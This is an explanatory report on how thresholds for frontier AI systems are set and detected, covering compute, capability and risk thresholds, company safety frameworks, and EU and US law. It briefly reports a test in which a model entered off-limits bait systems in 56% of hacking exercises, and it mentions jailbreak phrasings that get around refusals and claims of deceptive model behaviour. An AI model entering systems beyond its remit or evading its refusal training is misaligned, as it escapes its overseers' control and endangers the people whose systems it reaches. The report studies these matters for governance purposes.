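# Capability limits for AI systems: how thresholds are set and how crossings are detected

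## What a capability limit is

A capability limit is a rule that ties a developer's obligations to what its AI system can do. The rule may require the developer to strengthen safeguards on a system with a certain capability, stop work on it, or not build it at all. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published plan for handling models as they become more dangerous. Earlier models had reached at most High, the level below. Based on preliminary results, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), expanded its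 safety testing. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

### Frontier models and their tests

Astra is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. To make such a model, a developer first trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and computer code. Further training, much of which rewards the network for completing tasks well, turns it into an assistant or an agent that works with software tools over many steps. The result is a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. Engineers don't write the model's abilities into that file individually, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do.

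*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes how developers usually assess a model's capabilities. They start with an inexpensive test, comparing the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model they have already judged safe. If the new model does better, they look for bottlenecks, the steps that experts believe defeat most would-be attackers. For a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, one bottleneck may be laboratory skill, so developers test whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. The most expensive method simulates a large part of the threat from end to end. Novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the whole sequence, some with the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's uplift.

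### Capability, inclination and risk

A capability is something a system can do when a competent person tries to get it to do it, whether or not it normally does. A system's inclination, often called "propensity" in the technical literature, is what it tends to do of its own accord. The two can move in opposite directions. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. It also tested both models on very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment, where surrounding systems that the model was not supposed to enter served as bait. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after these systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. These are a company's figures for its own product in one artificial setting, so they are weak grounds for expecting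 the same result elsewhere.

Most limits nevertheless apply to capability, for a good reason that Holden Karnofsky explains in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding phrasings that get around the refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training altogether. A thief can therefore retrain a stolen model to comply while keeping its skills. If the concern is that the model itself will act without authority, its inclinations matter directly, but its capabilities still limit the damage it can do.

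Risk is a third concept, covering how likely harm is and how bad it would be. It depends on the model's capabilities, who can access it, what they want and how well their targets can defend themselves. The same weights pose a different risk on an isolated machine than as a free download. According to Pistillo (2025) in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, company policies use capability as a proxy for risk. They presume that a model above a certain level is too dangerous without protections. This presumption is convenient because a capability is easier to measure than the probability of disaster, but it also causes much of the difficulty.

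### The four parts of a limit

A load limit in engineering has the same structure in a simpler form. For a crane hook stamped with a limit of two tonnes, the quantity is the weight hanging from it, the level is two tonnes, the test is a scale, and the consequence of a heavier reading is that the crane does not lift. Any usable limit on AI needs the same four parts. Here are those parts in the Astra case and in an example that Karnofsky works out at length.

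| Part | OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, or at planning and carrying out attacks | Skill at advising someone who wants to build a weapon of mass destruction |
| Level | Working exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or new kinds of attack carried out from start to finish on a broad instruction | The person advised has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon |
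| Test | Automated benchmarks and assessments by experts | Trials with novices, or easier substitutes for them |
| Consequence | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Users cannot extract the advice, terrorists cannot steal the weights, or the developer does not keep the model |

The hook's maker based the two-tonne limit on a known point of failure. The maker pulled sample hooks apart on a machine, found that they broke at, say, ten tonnes, and divided by a safety factor of five. No AI developer knows the equivalent point for an AI system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* draws a similar contrast with aviation, where regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has hardly any such record, and the failures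 that matter most may be of kinds that nobody has seen.

Engineers can set a hook's load limit by dividing its breaking load by a safety factor. AI developers can't set capability limits this way because they don't know the equivalent of the breaking load, which is the level of skill at which a catastrophe becomes likely. They can measure, with some error, how good a model is at a dangerous task, but they can't work out this level from that measurement, and they can't find it by trying. Unlike a hook's breaking load, which is about the same whoever uses the hook, this level also depends on things outside the model. For example, the skill an attacker needs to shut down a power grid depends on how well the grid's operator has defended it that year. The level in an AI limit is therefore an expert judgement about where danger begins.

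### Limits that trigger safeguards and limits that forbid

Karnofsky's example is an if-then commitment, the form that most limits on AI have taken so far. If a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, delaying release or further development if necessary. He calls X a tripwire. In a 2024 follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment, he noted that most attempts to say which capabilities should be tripwires had come from AI companies, which are themselves bound by the tripwires.

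Karnofsky's account of the test shows how far practical tests are from the ideal one. The ideal experiment would give determined people with some money and no expertise a basic laboratory and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that has everything except the model. Nobody can run that experiment. The closest substitute has participants attempt laboratory work of similar difficulty on a pathogen that cannot spread between people. In a less realistic test, a human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat line, which shows where advice helps most and produces transcripts that testers can use to write automatic questions. The least realistic tests, which were the most common when Karnofsky wrote, cover only chemical and biological knowledge and are deliberately easier than the real task. Failing them is strong evidence that a model cannot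 do the real task, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it can.

The if-then form appeals for political reasons as much as technical ones. Someone who expects dangerous systems next year and someone who never expects them can sign the same commitment, since the second person thinks it will require little beyond the testing. It also helps developers plan, because if they expect to reach the tripwire in two years, they have two years to build the safeguards. Karnofsky says that he helped develop the idea and privately encouraged companies to adopt it, so he is writing as an advocate, though he is frank about the difficulties.

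*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises if-then commitments by imagining one written in 2020 that required a pause in development if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The essay claims that models have since met or nearly met every condition a person would have listed then, yet development has not paused. The example is hypothetical, and deceptive behaviour is more an inclination than a capability, so it does not show that any real commitment has failed. But it does expose a weakness in such commitments, because the people who write the conditions can change them as models come closer to meeting them.

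Some limits have no "then" of this kind, because they are meant to keep anyone from building the system. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, also on LessWrong, calls for the most powerful states to sign an agreement, verify one another's compliance and make sure that no one builds uncontrollable AI elsewhere. A practical way to tell a trigger from a prohibition is to ask whether the developer could add anything that would make the system permissible. The weapons adviser could become permissible with reliable filters and storage secure against theft. No addition would make uncontrollable AI permissible, since a system that people can reliably control is not the kind the treaty prohibits.

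In practice, triggers and prohibitions overlap. A trigger works as a prohibition until the safeguards it requires exist, and Karnofsky's developer may not even store the model until it can protect it. The treaty, in turn, starts from if-then commitments, which take effect when someone finds "red-line" capabilities in a frontier system. The more lasting difference is timing. A trigger can depend on measurements of an existing model, while a ban on building has to work before there is a model to measure, so it must rely on signs in weaker models or in training plans. A sceptic replied to the treaty proposal by asking whether the idea is to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there. The same question applies to any limit that relies on testing finished models with no margin.

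### From one company's policy to law

In 2023, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a company policy built on such limits. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, put the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, into effect on 19 September of that year. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

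On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertakes to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how it chose them, and to check how close its models come to them. If no mitigation can keep the risk below a threshold, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary, and each company decides what counts as intolerable, with advice from governments and others. Companies may define their thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so two companies could both keep the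 commitments while limiting different things.

At the same summit, 27 nations made a looser promise to work towards shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Later in 2024, Pistillo reports, seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary safety commitments. The companies in the Seoul agreement had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks, and many missed that deadline. By December 2025 there were twenty signatories, and METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six with no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. By then such frameworks had also entered the law through California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The California law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply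 with it.

Twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025. METR checked these policies for nine elements in that month's edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

| Element | Policies that contain it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Accountability, internal or external | 12 | none |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | none |
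| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Set times for evaluation | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Drawing out full capability in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

All twelve policies describe safeguards, but three don't state a capability that would require more of them. The policies differ most on the test and on the most burdensome consequence. Only six contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 (a company in the United Arab Emirates) and Microsoft.

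METR's count records only whether a policy contains an element, which is a low bar. NVIDIA's policy is among the eight counted as covering a halt to development because it briefly mentions mechanisms for pausing "when necessary". xAI is counted as having capability thresholds, but the two numerical criteria METR quotes from its policy measure a model's inclinations rather than its capabilities. One limits how often the model answers restricted questions, and the other limits how often it is dishonest. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the quality of twelve published frameworks, with much less encouraging results. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The paper also found that the wording was often too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company had kept its commitments.

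The policies have also changed since METR's count, which used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced that version with a complete rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, and had revised the policy three more times by the end of May. OpenAI is changing its framework too. Constantin (2026) reported the plan in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August, eleven days after the company's first announcement about Astra.

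## Limiting computing power, capability or risk

Thresholds for AI systems can be based on at least three quantities. A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a rule applies. A capability threshold is a level of skill at which an obligation begins, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen that spreads between people. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template: an AI system must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points.

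Koessler and colleagues treat training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. People care about risk, but compute is the easiest of the three to measure.

| | Training compute | Capability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| How closely does it track harm? | Loosely, by way of capability | More closely, though it leaves out attackers and defences | Directly, if the estimate is right |
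| Can anyone measure it before training ends? | Yes, developers can estimate it before they start | Only by forecasts or tests of half-trained models | Only by forecasts |
| Can outsiders measure it? | Yes, in part from records of chip use | Yes, if they have access to the model | Only with both the developer's test results and intelligence about attackers |
| How fast does the line go out of date? | Within a few years, perhaps within months | More slowly, as defences and attackers change | Slowly, though the estimates need constant revision |

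### Counting training operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training a large model takes so many FLOPs that people write the totals as powers of ten; 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act give two ways to count FLOPs, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, works through both.

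A developer can calculate the number of operations used in training, C, from the hardware as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the number of operations each chip can do per second at full speed, and U is the share of that speed it actually reached. The developer can also estimate C from the model as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. The factor of six is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the network processes a token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If a model uses only part of its network for each token,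 P counts only the active part.

The larger Thomson model took about 88,000 hours of chip time. At full speed the chips could have done 7.1 × 10²³ operations in that time, and the developer estimates that they did 4.6 × 10²³, about 65% of the maximum. If the developer had assumed a cautious 30%, its count would have been less than half as large. The model's estimated total is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold, so the difference doesn't matter here, but for a model near the threshold it could determine whether the law applies.

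The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The developer can contest the presumption. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to notify the government and report their safety tests for models above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order, but California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same threshold.

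Proposals for international treaties vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which give numbers. Those four would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, and one would also regulate training from 10²² upwards. The thousandfold spread among the bans suggests that the proposals are not based on a known point at which training becomes dangerous.

### The argument for compute

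Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out the advantages of compute. Put as an argument, with a premise about dual use that Koessler and colleagues supply, the case runs like this:

1. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Researchers have found regular relationships between the two, known as scaling laws.
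2. More capable models can do more harm, because the same skill serves good and bad ends. A model that helps scientists design medicines may help terrorists design toxins.
3. A developer can estimate its compute before training, and outsiders such as the companies that rent out chips can check the figure without seeing trade secrets.
4. Compute costs money, so a high line falls on the richest developers and spares small ones.
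5. A compute line is therefore a cheap and early way to find the models that deserve a closer look.

The conclusion is only that the threshold is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, not that every model above it is dangerous or that every model below it is safe. A critic therefore has to show that it is a poor way to choose them.

Compute thresholds can miss specialised models, which can be dangerous in one field without being large. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate it anyway. The Act allows this, because the Commission can classify a model by its capabilities or impact even when its training compute is below that threshold.

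### Better algorithms

Engineers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous capability first appeared in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, developers could reproduce it below the EU's threshold after about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest.

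Compute can drive capability even as the compute needed for a given capability falls. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that high compute explained most of the performance of the leading models, whose training compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold. Yet the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score of 15% had fallen 50-fold, or 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Compute is therefore useful for identifying the leading models at a given time, but it is a poor measure of a fixed level of skill over several years.

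A regulator therefore has to decide what the threshold is for, because the two possible aims require moving it in opposite directions. To keep covering only the leading developers, the regulator must raise the threshold as they use more compute. If the aim is instead to keep covering models with a particular dangerous skill, the regulator must lower it as training such models takes less compute, and will end up supervising more and smaller developers. *The Closing Window* warns that compute controls would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

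Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. The drawback is that a model can drop out of coverage without becoming any less capable. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that capabilities that appear at the frontier are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

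### Reasoning at the time of use

A model's performance also depends on how much compute is used to run it, which researchers call inference compute. A model can use more of it by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by making many attempts at a problem and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses these methods. These numbers are illustrative, not experimental results. None of the legal compute thresholds the paper reviews attaches any obligation to inference.

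The obvious fix is to count inference too, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends for any measure of performance, but this would give up much of compute's appeal as a single number known early. A developer knows its training total when training ends, whereas users decide afterwards how long to let the model work on a problem.

Capability thresholds have a similar problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that testers should report capability as a curve showing how performance changes with the compute allowed, rather than as a single score. A model may fail a hacking exercise with little compute but pass it with more. If a rule names the exercise but not the amount of compute, it is unclear whether that model has crossed the threshold.

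### Models trained on other models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model thus gains skill that came from the compute used to train the larger model. The Commission's guidelines address this by including the original model's compute in the small model's total, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This works when one company trains both models, but a developer that distills a competitor's model through a paid service usually has no reliable compute figure to add.

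Deciding which computation to count is also hard when a large model generates some of the training data for a smaller one. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to a deployed model's parameters, unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion.

Under the guidelines, a company that significantly modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties, and the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. However, fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A company could therefore teach a model a dangerous speciality while staying far below the one-third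 threshold.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Efficiency gains and distillation mostly help developers who are catching up. GPT-5 is a more difficult case for compute limits because it was a frontier model. OpenAI released it in August 2025 as the successor to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train, even though it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding.

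According to Epoch, developers once used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training, in which the network learns to predict text, as for the post-training that follows. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made post-training far more productive. On Epoch's rough figures, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. Epoch says OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model because it was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time and data to apply them at GPT-4.5's scale.

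These are outside estimates, and they cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. Epoch expected the dip to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the budget, and further gains would then require much bigger runs again.

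This doesn't matter if both models exceed a compute threshold, which then covers them whichever used more. But a lawmaker who set a threshold by projecting the old trend would have been badly wrong. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that earlier GPT releases were each about a hundred times larger than the one before, a pattern that would have put GPT-5's pre-training at 10²⁷ operations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use pre-training compute as their example of how a proxy can go wrong. They accept that regulators need simple proxies, which companies can predict and officials can administer, but warn against tying a rule to one particular way of using compute.

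### What capability adds

A capability threshold does not weaken when training requires less computation. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon is equally dangerous whether it took 10²⁶ operations to train or 10²³. However, regulators cannot use a capability threshold to identify in advance which training runs to watch, because a firm measurement requires the finished model, although developers can forecast a model's skills or test it partway through training. Outsiders also need access to the model, which only its developer can give before release.

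Capability thresholds also leave out attackers and defences, which help determine the risk. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe and gave little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may never get access to the model or defences may improve. It also makes thresholds hard to compare across fields. Hacking and biology skills have no common unit, so a company could unknowingly tolerate far more danger in one field than in the other.

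### Using risk to set the capability line

A regulator can express the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, either expected deaths or economic damage, and apply one standard to both. Other industries already set limits this way. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

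Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, partly because a risk threshold limits the harm itself and so cannot restrict a harmless capability by mistake. It also lets companies find the cheapest way to stay below it, so it does not lock in today's safeguards. And because the threshold is written down beforehand, a company can't look at its new model's risk and then decide that this level was acceptable all along.

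Their main objection to relying on such thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risk well. There are few past failures to learn from, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about attackers and weak points in society. A company that cannot change a limit set in advance may also be tempted to lower its risk estimate instead, and with so much uncertainty the lower number will look plausible. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate experts about each step of an attack so that no one person controls the total.

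Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, which involves putting a value on lives and weighing harms against benefits such as scientific advances. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make this decision implicitly whenever they release a model. They regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to make it.

Under their proposal, a regulator or company first states the risk it will accept. It then maps the ways a model could contribute to harm and looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and it is paired with safeguards that should bring the risk back below the limit. From then on, the company mainly tests capabilities. Until risk estimates become more reliable, the proposal uses them to inform the choice of threshold but not to determine it.

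Basing a capability threshold on a risk estimate lets people make the estimate before a particular model is waiting for release, and gives outsiders time to dispute their reasoning. A company that instead estimates risk afresh for each release does so when it has the most to gain from a low estimate. Risk is still hard to estimate, and any error in the estimate carries over to the threshold.

### Limits defined by outcomes

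An outcome-based threshold is meant to focus on harm without requiring an estimate of its probability. The Frontier Model Forum traces the approach to a framework that Meta published in February 2025. The developer lists outcomes it considers intolerable, describes scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause them, and tests whether its own model could "uniquely enable" one. The forum sees this as a possible link between capability and risk thresholds. The scenarios should also stay relevant longer than a list of skills, because the steps of a biological attack change more slowly than AI models do.

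A model does not "uniquely" enable a scenario if a competitor's released model already enables it, so a series of companies could each pass the test while the danger grew. Koessler and colleagues identify the same problem in risk thresholds that count only the risk a model adds. If a company may include its competitors' expected models in the baseline, each company can behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. A developer using either approach therefore has to say what it is comparing its model with.

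### What experts think

In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society about thresholds for advanced AI systems. The 166 who took part rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the results in August 2025 as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*.

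| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be risk thresholds | 1.07 |
| There should be training compute thresholds | 0.28 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute should help identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Capability thresholds should indicate when a system needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
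| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| A risk threshold should work as a strict rule for decisions | 0.00 |

The experts surveyed disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute. Those from the private sector, about a fifth of the sample, leaned against using compute even to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). The private-sector experts were also neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk (−0.08), while the others leaned in favour (0.70). They may know better how quickly a compute count stops being a useful measure, but some of them work for companies the rules would bind. The experts as a whole strongly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and agreed that companies may play down risks to stay below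 a threshold (1.44).

The survey moderately supports Koessler and colleagues' scheme, but this support is not wholly independent because Schuett worked on both papers and the survey took its definitions from the earlier one. The experts also answered just as the new reasoning methods were appearing, before most of the evidence on inference and GPT-5 existed.

### A job for each quantity

Compute is best suited to deciding who is covered. Regulators need to decide this early, and a mistake is tolerable if its only immediate result is a closer look. If a harmless model is included, its developer has to do some testing, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that expert officials could quickly grant exemptions. Missing a dangerous model is worse, so a compute threshold needs regular revision and a second route to coverage, like the one proposed for ESM3.

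Capability is better suited than computing power to deciding what a developer must do. Strong protection of the weights or a halt to development is too expensive to require, and too important to waive, based on the number of operations used in training. Tests of what the model can do should determine whether a developer must take these measures.

Risk justifies where a capability threshold is set. Any explanation of why a developer must act at one level of capability and not at a lower one has to refer to the harm expected at each. AI law does not yet provide that explanation. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) found that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) found no specific method for calculating risk in either the Act's original impact assessment or the Commission's later guidelines.

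## How current thresholds are worded

For now, developers write their own capability thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind worry about much the same disasters but word their thresholds very differently. All three have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but only OpenAI and Google DeepMind have one for cyberattacks.

### Which versions are in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, its fifth version that year. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, replaced version 3.0 (2025) after seven months.

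The thresholds that OpenAI applied to Astra come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. Press reports such as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the company's plan of 18 August 2026 as a rewrite. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), however, OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the framework to fit future models and cover safeguards during training as well as release, and it gave no new thresholds. It was still using the old ratings on 5 November, when it released a hacking model to vetted customers and rated it Critical, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The April 2025 wording is therefore the one to compare with the others.

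These policies are voluntary, and the companies address some of their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI warns that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also uses separate documents where a law, such as California's Senate Bill 53, sets its own definition. A regulator may therefore hold a company to a different document from the one that gets the most public attention.

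### The texts side by side

OpenAI has two levels in each field, High and Critical. Anthropic has two for biological and chemical weapons, one for existing kinds of weapon and one for new kinds. Google DeepMind has "critical" levels for severe risks and, in some fields, lower "tracked" levels for significant ones. The Google DeepMind entries below give the general definitions of these levels.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
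|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, lower level | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to "create known biological or chemical threats" | Non-novel weapons: the model can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | Tracked: "significant risks" that may appear at a lower capability than the critical level |
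| Biological and chemical weapons, upper level | Critical: the model can enable an expert to "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can make a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention" | Novel weapons: the model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | Critical: without safeguards, the model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm" |
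| Cyberattack, lower level | High: the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | None | None |
| Cyberattack, upper level | Critical: the model can write exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | None | Critical: the same definition as for weapons |

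A "hardened" system is one that its owner has strengthened against attack. A "threat vector" is a means of causing harm. OpenAI's example of a biological threat vector is a new agent comparable to those in Class A, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's category for the most dangerous agents.

Few other developers can be compared closely with the three in the table, though Meta's rule that a model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe is a useful contrast. None of the twelve companies whose policies METR compared is Chinese, and Zhipu had still not published the framework it promised at the Seoul summit.

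### What each wording turns on

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a person could do with the model or what the model could do alone. A model reaches the High level if it makes familiar kinds of attack more likely or more frequent, and the Critical level if it poses dangers with no ready precedent. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from the model with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, before the public had today's chatbots.

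Google DeepMind's staff trace the main foreseeable ways in which a model could cause severe harm and define the critical level as the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to cause it. The level therefore concerns how much danger the model would add if nobody restrained it. An advantage of this approach is that skills that play no part in a disaster cannot trigger the level by accident. A disadvantage is that an outsider who disputes a result may have to dispute the company's whole account of how an attack would unfold, as well as the model's test scores.

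Anthropic's thresholds depend mainly on the class of weapon and the kind of person the model replaces. The level for non-novel weapons concerns people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, while the level for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team. Footnotes explain most of the terms. Such a team might have millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from leading universities, but it lacks expertise held by a small number of world-leading specialists ("e.g., hundreds"). To meet the level for novel weapons, the model must enable the team to do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, when with only 2023's AI models the team would have had to recruit a specialist. The resulting weapon must also be capable of causing a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

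The companies' thresholds also refer to different amounts of harm. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as at least thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A weapon that could kill 50,000 people, far fewer than the millions killed by COVID-19, would meet that definition but fall far short of Anthropic's standard for novel weapons. It might still meet Anthropic's standard for non-novel weapons.

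### Models that cross one company's line and not another's

If a model connected to laboratory equipment could produce a known, legally controlled pathogen from start to finish without human help, OpenAI would have to rate it Critical, because its upper level covers full production of a "regulated or novel" biological threat. Anthropic's upper level would not apply, because the pathogen is not new. Its lower level would apply if the model significantly helped people with basic training to get and use a catastrophic weapon. OpenAI treats the removal of human labour as a new kind of danger even when the weapon is already known, and Anthropic's two levels have no equivalent.

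A model that supplies the one step a leading virologist needs to create a new pathogen, but is useless to anyone less skilled, would meet OpenAI's Critical wording, which requires only that the model enable an expert. It would not meet Anthropic's, because a team without such a virologist would still have to recruit one. Anthropic's wording fits the worry that AI will spread rare expertise to many more groups. OpenAI's also covers the few people who already have most of that expertise, some of whom could be dangerous.

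A model might help a novice make a known chemical agent but give no help with releasing it. That model could meet OpenAI's High threshold, which refers to creating the threat. Anthropic's threshold requires help with both getting and deploying a weapon, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophe. A company that tests only laboratory skill could therefore have enough evidence for OpenAI's threshold but too little for Anthropic's.

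The frameworks also differ in which subjects they cover. Google DeepMind groups radiological and nuclear weapons with biological and chemical ones. OpenAI places them in a "research category", which has no High or Critical level, and promises to consult the US government about stronger safeguards if a model could meaningfully help with such weapons. Anthropic's weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind also has a critical level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

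The policies differ most on cyber capability. A model with Astra's skills is at OpenAI's highest level, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

### When the capability is already available elsewhere

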